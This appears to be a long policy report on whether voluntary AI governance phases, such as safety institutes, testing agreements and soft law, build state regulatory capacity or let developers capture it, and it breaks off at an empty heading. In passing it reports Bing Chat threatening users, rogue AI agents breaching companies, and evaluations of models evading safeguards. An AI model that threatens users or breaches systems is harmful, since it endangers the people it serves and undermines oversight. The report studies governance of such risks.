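# Do voluntary AI governance phases build the state's capacity to regulate?

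## What is a voluntary phase, and what counts as regulatory capacity?

A voluntary phase in AI governance is a period in which a government deals with AI developers through agreements, pledges, testing and guidance, before or instead of binding law. The UK, the US, Canada and Japan each entered one in 2023 or early 2024. The European Union instead passed a statute, the AI Act, in 2024.

Regulatory capacity is a state's ability to write, apply and revise rules. People disagree about whether a voluntary phase builds it. Some think officials use the phase to learn what the technology does, hire people who understand it and work out how to test it, so that any later law rests on knowledge the state would otherwise lack. Others think developers use it to settle which risks matter and how to measure them, so that any later law uses the developers' terms.

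### Soft law and its instruments

Most of what a government does in a voluntary phase is soft law. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) uses the term for instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, professional guidelines, private standards and certification schemes. He supports soft law largely because he thinks traditional regulation suits AI poorly. AI spans the remits of many agencies, and it changes faster than traditional rulemaking can follow (the pacing problem). Officials can adopt and revise a code fairly quickly, try several at once and apply them across borders.

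Marchant acknowledges that only conscientious firms comply with voluntary measures, that vague wording makes compliance hard to check, and that a firm can sign up to a code mainly to look as if it is dealing with a problem. Outsiders can provide some of the missing enforcement, as when an insurer makes good practice a condition of cover. Marchant also quotes an April 2018 recommendation by the UK House of Lords that sums up the hopeful view of voluntary phases. The Lords wanted a cross-sector AI code which, in time, "could provide the basis for statutory regulation".

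Voluntary AI governance relies mainly on testing agreements, evaluations and pre-deployment testing. Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model so that officials can run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The US AI Safety Institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a developer releases a model. The UK's institute did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

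An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced models and develops ways to measure their risks, usually without enforcement power. The UK's institute, founded in November 2023, was the template for the others.

A guidance document sets out what a government expects of developers. Canada issued a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes it as a set of commitments on matters such as accountability, fairness, human oversight and robustness.

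For this report, what happens to a firm that refuses to comply is a more useful test of whether a phase is voluntary than an instrument's formal legal status. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes instruments by formal status and ignores their practical effect, so a supervisor's published expectations usually count as soft law however closely firms follow them. Japan's parliament enacted an AI law in June 2025, but Baker McKenzie's *Is Japan's AI governance really soft* points out that the Act carries no penalties and that policy still runs through guidelines and industry codes. Japan is therefore still in a voluntary phase by this test. The EU's codes of practice belong to a binding regime, because a developer may decline to follow one but must then prove compliance with the AI Act by more burdensome means.

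### From Bletchley to December 2026

In July 2023 the White House obtained the first large set of voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that officials and executives negotiated them without public deliberation or any authority from Congress. In November 2023 the UK hosted governments and companies at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park. The governments signed a declaration there on risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and the UK and the US announced their safety institutes. Japan followed with its own in February 2024.

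At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers made voluntary frontier-safety commitments, and ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes. Many developers have since published a frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's AI Act also became law in 2024, with a new AI Office to enforce it.

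The summits then moved away from their original subject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the US and the UK declined to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, while more than eighty states and organisations, including the US and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. The UK's institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. In June of that year, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

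In December 2026 voluntary and binding regimes exist side by side. The EU has a statute with sanctions, and Japan has one without. In August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later it had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October the British government moved towards compulsion with a new clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

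### What AI safety institutes are

The fullest early account of the institutes is an October 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues, which is now out of date. They counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute and called three of them, the UK, the US and Japan, the first wave. The first-wave institutes were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They worked on research, standards and cooperation, and all three areas involved evaluations.

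The bodies differed a good deal in resources and output. The EU's AI Office appears below for comparison because it did similar testing work from inside a regulator.

| Body | Place in government | Funding | Evaluation work by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 | Published tests on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and evasion of safeguards; released its testing software, Inspect |
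| US AI Safety Institute | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/25 | Detailed plans, no published overview of results |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Plans to examine methods and draw on other institutes' research, with no R&D of its own |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Planned, alongside enforcement of the AI Act |

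The institutes' lack of powers was deliberate, or at least convenient. Araujo and colleagues argue that it spared them the procedures and political fights that come with enforcement, and let them stay small and hire specialists. They also warn that officials who depend on a company's goodwill for access may grow reluctant to press it. This is one route to regulatory capture, where industry influence makes policy benefit the regulated firms and harm the public.

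The American body has moved away from that early description. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main federal contact for testing. Its listed tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating national-security risks and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but they do not include enforcement.

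### Five parts of regulatory capacity

*Contesting regulatory capacity* (Queiroz Cunha and Lodge, 2025) observes that scholars of public administration agree that capacity matters but disagree about what it is. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe capacity directly. *Is Administrative Capacity a Useful Concept?*, a review of the political science literature, finds a fairly stable core idea, an ability or trait of an organisation that explains outcomes better than anything observable does. Outsiders can only infer it from evidence such as staff numbers, published methods and decisions that hold up.

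In *Capacity in regulation*, Lodge and Mennicken (2017) try to explain why regulators with similar statutory powers perform differently. They look at funding (its amount and stability), technical skill, staff numbers, and the ability to obtain and process information. A regulator needs to use these resources to build four abilities, which they call analytical (diagnosing and forecasting developments), delivery (organising the regulatory process), oversight (monitoring and enforcing) and coordination (bringing scattered bodies together).

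The UK had evidence of its regulators' shortages before its voluntary phase began. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 Alan Turing Institute report commissioned by the government's Office for AI, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. Many regulators were at an early stage with AI. They lacked knowledge, skills and money, struggled to attract and keep talent, coordinated poorly with one another and wanted a shared vocabulary. The Turing researchers proposed a politically independent hub to pool expertise, which regulators would join by choice. Their findings are a useful baseline for judging later changes in capacity. Sectoral regulators need to be assessed separately from a national institute that tests frontier models, because the institute can flourish while the regulators, who will have to apply many of the rules, remain as short of people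 as they were in 2022.

The capacity to regulate advanced AI can usefully be divided into five parts: information, expertise, evaluation methods, legal powers and independence. Money is not listed separately because it matters through what it buys.

In practice, information about models and firms comes first, because developers hold most of it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, notes that companies often keep key facts proprietary. The state needs expert staff to turn this information into judgements, and it competes with very rich employers to hire them. The UK institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the talent, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Evaluation methods are a separate asset from the people who devise them. If a test is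 documented well enough for another team to repeat, it remains usable after staff leave, and a rule can refer to it.

Legal powers are the authority to demand documents, require access to a model, or stop a release. The EU's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions, but most institutes can do neither.

Regulators can be independent of politicians and of the firms they regulate, and the wording of a statute is a poor guide to either. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) distinguish formal independence (terms of office, rules on dismissal, the source of the budget) from independence in practice, which they judge by signs such as how often people move between the regulator and the bodies it should be independent of, how often the two are in contact, and who influences the budget. Among 16 European regulators, formal independence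 from elected politicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in independence from them in practice, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Sweden's financial regulator had strong formal independence but was not very independent in practice, while the reverse was true of Germany's. Sixteen cases are few, but they are enough to show that a regulator's independence cannot be inferred from its founding document.

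A body can be strong in one part of regulatory capacity and have almost nothing in another. The UK's AISI is the standard example. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, credited it with world-class technical capacity but found that it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had little connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Four months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers of access to models and of a power to stop. The EU seemed to have the opposite problem in 2024. Its AI Office had the powers, but Araujo and colleagues doubted that it had the talent, resources or access to work at the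 forefront of evaluation.

CAISSI has a different weakness. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CAISSI could still be skilled at testing under that arrangement, but it probably couldn't be independent of politicians. Lodge and Mennicken thought capacity-rich regulation was highly unlikely wherever people can undermine any decision by appealing directly to political masters.

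### Four questions and a missing comparison

Whether a voluntary phase built capacity comes down to four questions.

1. Did the state acquire the capacity? Meetings and signed agreements do not count unless they left people, methods or information inside government.
2. Did it keep it? Staff leave, budgets end and governments change. Capacity that rests on a single minister's interest or a single grant is on loan.
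3. Could it use it independently of developers and of political pressure? An institute that loses access whenever it publishes something unwelcome cannot.
4. Did later law draw on it?

BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. This is good evidence that soft law can supply the ideas for hard law, but weak evidence about capacity, because a parliament can copy a principle into a statute even if no official knows how to test a model against it. A legal duty that relies on a test, threshold or reporting format that officials worked out during the voluntary phase would be stronger evidence.

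Even four favourable answers would not show that voluntary cooperation built the capacity. Capacity may have grown because AI advanced. Safety evaluation grew quickly inside companies and a few non-profit groups in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed, and some of its methods would probably have reached governments under any legal arrangement.

Regulatory capacity may also have grown because governments funded it. By October 2024 the British and American institutes were both about a year old and both depended on voluntary access to models, though the American one had signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI only that August. The UK had £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US had $10 million and around a dozen staff, and only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The comparison is rough because the two budgets cover different periods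 and the UK had a head start from a taskforce it set up in April 2023. But both countries were in a voluntary phase, so that cannot explain the difference between them.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies opened their models to the institutes partly because refusing risked stronger enforcement later. Political scientists would call this a legislative threat, meaning how likely firms think binding law is if cooperation fails. Where companies gave access because of this threat, the access came from the state's power to legislate and would probably shrink as legislation became less likely.

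Crediting the voluntary form itself would require signs of something that compulsion tends to discourage, such as a developer disclosing an embarrassing result because there was no penalty for it, or officials scrapping a bad test within weeks because no regulation required it. The EU, which has been building its capacity under a statute, is the closest thing to a control group, but it is a poor one because it also differs from the UK and the US in its funding, its talent and its distance from the companies that build the models.

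## Why might a voluntary phase teach a government how to regulate?

A law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities has to settle which abilities matter, how to test for them and what result counts as a failure. Supporters of a voluntary phase think officials need experience with the models to settle these points well, and that they can get it sooner by agreement with developers than by waiting for a legislature to act. Only some of this learning depends on developers' cooperation.

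### What officials could learn

Developers know far more about their models than governments do. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, thought this gap caused or worsened many of the policy problems of the time, such as the rapid spread of facial recognition. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, a method Whittlestone and Clark considered too ad hoc and too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI systems themselves, and to do so repeatedly, so that officials could see changes coming. Otherwise, they predicted, new products would surprise policymakers, legislatures would respond with hurried, imprecise laws, and companies would fund their own measurement schemes, built around commercial interests.

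Whittlestone, who was at Cambridge, and Clark, who was at the developer Anthropic, asked very little of companies in their proposal. It ruled out privileged access to firms' internal information, so governments would study products that any customer could buy, published papers and benchmarks (standard tests that researchers use to compare systems). Public sources have become less informative since then. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and that developers have since become more selective about what they release.

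An official who wants to see a model before release has to ask the company for access or compel the company to provide it. Asking has an advantage early on, when officials do not yet know what a company records, because they can have an open-ended conversation about it, whereas a reporting rule has to specify what firms must report.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what regulators would need to know about "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could seriously endanger the public. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. Dangerous abilities in such models may appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and copies or imitations can spread quickly. Regulation would need safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers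 are doing, and a way to make developers comply. The authors warned that regulators who do not understand the technology may aim at the wrong targets or do unintended harm. They listed voluntary disclosure as one source of information, along with mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection.

Officials can also learn by running tests. NIST, the US standards agency, did this with face recognition before any AI safety institute existed. In 2018 Gender Shades, an academic project that built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. NIST then tested more than a hundred systems in 2019, found significant demographic disparities and published some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. NIST is not a regulator and did not need a new statute for this work. The tests gave the government a reusable method and a detailed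 record of results.

Whittlestone and Clark expected such work to train people too, so they wanted the core of it done inside government. Contractors could do the specialised parts, but technical staff employed by the government could also advise other departments and help design rules. Soft law may train people outside government as well. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) describes soft-law documents as proto-statutes that help train the lawyers, auditors and standards engineers needed for later enforcement.

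This recruitment does not require the phase to be voluntary. A regulator with statutory powers can hire specialists if it has the money, and its staff might learn more because companies cannot turn them away.

The state of evaluation methods is a better reason to legislate slowly. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had a robust, comprehensive set of tests for the dangers they had in mind. They proposed that developers try out safety practices with academics and civil society. The practices that worked could become national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. EU product-safety law has divided the work in a similar way since the 1980s. Legislation sets a requirement, and technical standards spell out what a phrase such as "sufficiently robust" means in practice.

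A legislature that skips the trial stage could write a bad test into law. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured how capable a model was in general. A statute requiring a high score on one of those benchmarks would have rewarded developers for building more capable models, whether or not they were safer.

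Officials have made this argument. The legal scholar Gary Marchant recalls a private meeting of US federal agencies on nanotechnology in Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), an interview with him and fellow legal scholar Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez. At the meeting, held about 15 years earlier, every agency said it would have to rely on soft law at first, because regulations needed definitions and measurement methods that the agencies expected would take ten years to develop.

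Early rules can also go out of date, and guidance is easier to drop or revise than law. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might begin by identifying frontier models by the computing power used to train them. But they added that better data and algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computing power, and that their definition was too imprecise to regulate with. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Marchant argues that legislatures often act before anyone has understood or agreed on the problem.

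A government that waits to avoid outdated rules may never pass any. In the same essay, Marchant mentions that the US still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after he took part in discussions about whether only hard law could govern it. In a 2021 report that *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes, he and Gutierrez predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future, so they did not think of it as a short preparatory stage.

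Much soft law would teach officials very little. Gutierrez and Marchant collected 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, over a third of them created by the public sector. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. The Gulf study found the same weakness in ethics codes that demand "algorithmic transparency" but omit any audit procedure. Officials who publish such a code without checking systems against it gain no experience of auditing. The argument that voluntary phases teach governments to regulate therefore supports programmes that test systems, but lends little support to lists of principles.

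Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to build organisations and habits that formal regulation could use later. They did not think voluntary measures would be enough, and thought government would have to set standards and ensure compliance. They reserved licensing, which a US order ruled out in 2026, for the highest-risk activities.

### A bargaining model of disclosure

The argument so far assumes that developers will show officials useful information, which depends partly on what they expect to happen if they refuse. In the Carnegie Council interview, Gutierrez says successful soft-law programmes have worked for one of three reasons. The first is that government sets expectations and firms believe that law will follow if they ignore them. The second is that an industry wants to avoid legislation, as the video game industry did when it created its own rating board to avoid labels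 mandated by Congress. Both of these reasons depend on a threat of legislation. The third is that firms benefit directly from taking part, for example through a better reputation or protection in court.

Economists have studied the threat of regulation in pollution control. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a regulator that could offer a firm a subsidy or threaten it with regulation to get it to cooperate. The agreement they reached could protect the environment more or less than regulation would have, depending on how likely regulation was, what a subsidy would cost society and which side had more bargaining power (Segerson, 1998, *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*). In the earlier *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a firm generally agreed to cut more pollution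 when legislation was more likely.

In these models, a firm accepts an agreement if complying would cost no more than it expects to pay by holding out. The same reasoning can be adapted to information.

Suppose a developer refuses to cooperate, and a law that would cost it L then follows with probability p. Refusing has an expected cost of pL. If the developer instead hands over some information x, it pays c(x) in staff time, security and lost confidentiality, and law follows with probability q(x). It cooperates when

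c(x) + q(x)L ≤ pL

This is the same as p − q(x) ≥ c(x)/L, which means the disclosure has to reduce the chance of a law by enough to justify the effort of making it.

The numbers in the table are invented. Handing over the information costs the firm 2. The law would cost it 100, so refusing has an expected cost of 30 when p = 0.3 and 5 when p = 0.05.

| What the firm would hand over | Probability of law afterwards (q) | Expected cost of cooperating | Choice if p = 0.3 | Choice if p = 0.05 |
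|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless information | 0.05 | 7 | Cooperates | Refuses |
| Information that reveals a hazard | 0.35 | 37 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Access to a model with a 10% chance of revealing a hazard | 0.08 | 10 | Cooperates | Refuses |

At p = 0.3 the firm discloses the harmless information, since its loss is 7 if it discloses and 30 if it doesn't. It withholds the hazard, since disclosing would raise its loss from 30 to 37. Officials would receive more and more documents from a company that looked cooperative, but would learn little about the dangers that might justify a law. Pollution agreements have less of this problem, because a firm that cuts its pollution removes some of the reason to legislate, whereas revealing a hazard gives officials a reason to do so.

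A testing agreement can partly solve this if the firm signs it before anyone knows the results. In the last row, the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that testers will find a hazard. The average probability of law is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.08, so cooperating costs 10 and the firm agrees. With these numbers, it would agree as long as it thought the chance of a hazard was below about 77%. Officials could therefore find something that the firm would never have volunteered. This is probably the model's best argument for voluntary testing, though it is weaker if the firm has already tested its AI system and knows roughly what officials will see.

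If p falls to 0.05 and q stays the same, refusing costs only 5, so the firm stops sharing harmless information and stops giving access to its model. If q falls in proportion to p, sharing the harmless information costs about 2.8, and the firm keeps sharing it until p falls to about 0.024. The firm was already hiding the hazard and would keep hiding it in either case. Routine cooperation might therefore look healthy for some time after the threat weakens.

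Firms can weaken the threat of legislation themselves. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), Fleckinger and Glachant let a firm reduce some of its pollution before talks begin. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed, so the chance of a law passing, p, falls and the firm has less reason to agree to much. They found that self-regulation made society worse off when the regulator could settle for an agreement, and better off when legislation was the only option. The finding disappears if they instead assume that the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is but not its chance of passing. Still, a developer that published a reassuring safety policy could in principle reduce the pressure on it to open its models.

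If one developer's cooperation makes a law less likely for the whole industry, its competitors also benefit, without disclosing anything. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely.

A deadline might keep the threat of regulation credible. In a 1998 paper on farm pollution, Segerson proposes giving farmers a fixed period to meet a water-quality target voluntarily, with an explicit threat of mandatory controls if they miss it. The regulator has to be prepared to carry out the threat, or farmers have no reason to believe it. A voluntary phase for AI could work the same way, with the government legislating if developers had not provided specified access by a set date. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat, though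 using threats has disadvantages as well as advantages.

The model leaves out several reasons why a firm might disclose a hazard. Its staff may care about safety, or want help because they do not know how to fix the problem. It may fear for its reputation if the hazard comes out later. Government can also offer things the firm cannot get elsewhere, such as classified information about who is trying to steal its models. These benefits play the role of the subsidy in Segerson and Miceli's original. In the example, benefits worth 7 or more would be enough to make the firm disclose. Officials might also treat a refusal as a sign that something is wrong, which would raise p for any firm that stayed silent.

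The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that the firm already has the information. Casper and colleagues describe common legal advice that companies should not write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A firm that follows this advice may never create the evidence officials hope to receive.

### Does waiting for evidence become a reason for delay?

Casper and colleagues object to learning first and legislating later. A government that will act only on strong evidence may wait a very long time if companies control much of that evidence. Their example is Bing Chat, an AI system that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on what had caused them, and no rule required it to.

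Casper and colleagues also note that companies facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain and climate change delayed it by calling for more research. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues see similarities in the arguments against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They worry that requests for evidence are easy to misuse, though they do not think everyone who makes them is acting in bad faith.

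Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, since rules about documentation and reporting produce the missing information and usually cost much less to follow. California's later "trust but verify" approach follows a similar logic.

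They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the UK had adopted one, its institute, while the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part.

In the bargaining model, a firm that would lose 37 by revealing a hazard and 30 by hiding it will reveal it only if the expected penalty for hiding it is at least 7. A voluntary phase has no such penalty, so the firm would hide the hazard. Even with a penalty, the government would need some chance of catching the firm, which audits and whistleblowers could provide.

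Supporters of evidence-based policy can reply that Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article Casper and colleagues criticise most, reserved their high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. They also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although they did not say what regulators should do about them. Officials also have to understand the reports that a process rule produces. The first item on Casper and colleagues' own list is a government institute that would study risks, test systems and publish practices that developers are encouraged to follow, similar to the one the UK set up in 2023. Casper and colleagues also concede that, until agencies can evaluate risks well, thresholds based on computing power or cost may be the only workable way to decide which models to cover.

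This is a good reason to build an institute early, but a much weaker reason to keep disclosure voluntary while the institute grows, because officials could run tests by agreement and receive mandatory reports at the same time. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, on the grounds that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also says that the study of how AI could cause catastrophe is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Officials evidently still needed to experiment with methods in August 2026, three years after the first voluntary commitments.

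### What the argument predicts

If voluntary phases teach governments to regulate, a state should come out of one with people, methods and information it did not have before, and later law should draw on them. Officials should be choosing tests themselves instead of leaving the choice to developers. They should also have abandoned some tests, because officials who keep every method they try are probably not experimenting much. Some of the people who did this work should later work in the ministries and regulators that write and enforce the rules.

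If a voluntary phase teaches a government how to regulate, its later statutes and technical standards should leave out the tests that failed and need fewer early corrections than rules written without that experience. If ministers still say they know too little to legislate after the government has spent years testing models, either the government hasn't learned as predicted or it is using ignorance as an excuse not to legislate.

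The bargaining model also predicts that developers will share routine information more readily than evidence of hazards, and will agree more easily to tests whose results they cannot foresee. When law becomes less likely, developers should reduce the access they give, starting with whatever is most burdensome to provide. If access stays the same after a government has plainly given up on legislation, reputation, help with security or a real interest in safety must be motivating developers more than the threat of law.

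## How could a voluntary phase hand control to developers?

A voluntary phase puts officials and developers in regular contact. Officials learn how models work, while developers learn what worries officials and how to reassure them. Critics think the developers gain more. They fear that officials will end up looking for the risks that developers have named, using tests that developers devised, and will hesitate to criticise companies whose cooperation they need. Laws based on those officials' advice could be weak even if everyone meant well.

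### Influence and capture

Companies try to influence most policies that affect them, and officials often benefit, since rules for AI written without talking to developers would probably be bad. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore use the term "regulatory capture" only for policy outcomes that go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policies that officials thought of by themselves and good policies that companies lobbied for.

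The classic theory of regulatory capture, from a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, was about rules that are too strict. Established firms would support licensing, for example, because it kept new competitors out. Later scholars also counted rules that are too weak or not enforced. Accusing AI companies of capture can therefore mean either that they want heavy regulation or that they want none.

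Regulatory capture is hard to show. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the goals will disagree about which outcomes are bad. Showing that industry caused an outcome also requires knowing what officials would have done without its influence. A government that declines to regulate AI may have given in to lobbyists, or it may have wanted economic growth all along.

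Companies can also use accusations of regulatory capture themselves. Wei and colleagues mention research on Boston, where talk of captured regulators helped justify deregulating the city's ride-for-hire industry.

### How developers could gain control

The first way developers could gain control is through agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems, options and measures policymakers consider. For example, a developer might publish a frontier safety framework covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A new government institute that has few staff and needs results might then build tests for the same dangers, with advice from the developer's specialists. If legislators asked the institute a few years later what a law should cover, it would recommend what it knows how to measure. It would leave out police surveillance because nobody in government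 had a test for it, even though nobody had decided that it mattered less.

Yew and Judge (2025) explain in *Anti-Regulatory AI* how evaluations can also help to postpone legislation. Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which supports the voluntary promises in their frontier safety frameworks. But they also describe the science of evaluation as immature, which supports doing more research before legislating. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Government institutes and universities then carry out the research, some of it with company money, and their involvement makes the voluntary promises more credible.

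Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless. The case for learning before legislating rests on the same premise, that the tests are not ready, which may well be true. But tests can always be improved, so a government that lets developers decide when the science is mature could wait indefinitely.

Some governments invite companies to set the agenda. In September 2026, a White House official said that the companies had the most expertise and that the leading ones "need to come to a consensus on what they want" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

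Developers can also gain control a second way, by controlling what officials learn. They can withhold evidence of hazards, as the bargaining model predicts, or mislead officials with accurate material. One of Wei's interviewees described companies selectively sharing examples of responsible practice, both to make regulation seem less necessary and to shape what regulators consider good practice. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior government officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed useful information with points that suited the company. Officials need their own knowledge to tell the two apart, and they have little of it at the start of a voluntary phase.

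Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without anyone bribing or deceiving them, which is called cultural capture. Wei and colleagues take their account of it from Kwak, who argued in 2013 that financial regulators were more likely to adopt the positions of people they saw as part of their own group, people in their social circle, and people whose status or intellect they admired. An AI safety institute is exposed to all three influences because it needs staff who have the same training as developers' researchers and often already know them. Interviewees saw little sign that officials identified with the AI industry in the way financial regulators had identified with banks, but the interviews took place in early 2024, when there were hardly any AI regulators to observe.

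Some people move between government and the companies. Interviewees mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. They also mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt Mistral from some requirements. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, and one who used to work for a developer may still share its assumptions. The American institute has already lost a director over ties to a developer. Yet people who have worked for developers often know the most about the models, and a government that refused to hire them would have trouble testing those models.

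The last channel, dependence on access, is peculiar to voluntary arrangements. Suppose an institute finds something embarrassing about a model. Publishing it would have a public benefit b, but there is a probability r that the developer would respond by ending its agreement, which would cost the institute future access worth A. Officials who weigh these against each other will publish only if

b > rA

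The more an institute learns from its access, the larger A becomes, so the institutes that learn most have the most to lose by criticising a developer. Concern about access for next year's tests can lead officials to soften this year's report, even if the developer never threatens them.

Developers have reasons not to retaliate, since ending cooperation after a bad result would hurt their reputation and might make legislation more likely. A credible threat of legislation therefore keeps r low, and a legal right of access would bring it close to zero. An institute is most vulnerable when it has excellent access but no legal powers, and the government has lost interest in legislating.

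### What interviews found

The best-known study of these channels in AI policy is by Wei and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, and Harvard. Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with experts based in the EU or the UK, although the study was about US policy. Wei showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two other team members then coded the transcripts.

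| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' own safety policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators privately and at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
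| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Legislators like to be close to famous chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content |

Only one interviewee thought companies were obstructing procedures, and none thought they were privately threatening officials. Most worried about regulation that was too weak or absent. They also did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

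Interviews suit this question because lobbying mostly happens in private, and people close to it know things that no public record contains. But the counts measure how many interviews raised a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms probably led them to mention more of those mechanisms. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so nobody gave the companies' side. The interviews also took place before the US institute signed its first testing agreements. They are good evidence that informed outsiders were worried about agenda-setting, but they cannot show how testing agreements affect the officials who run them.

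### What coded news reports found

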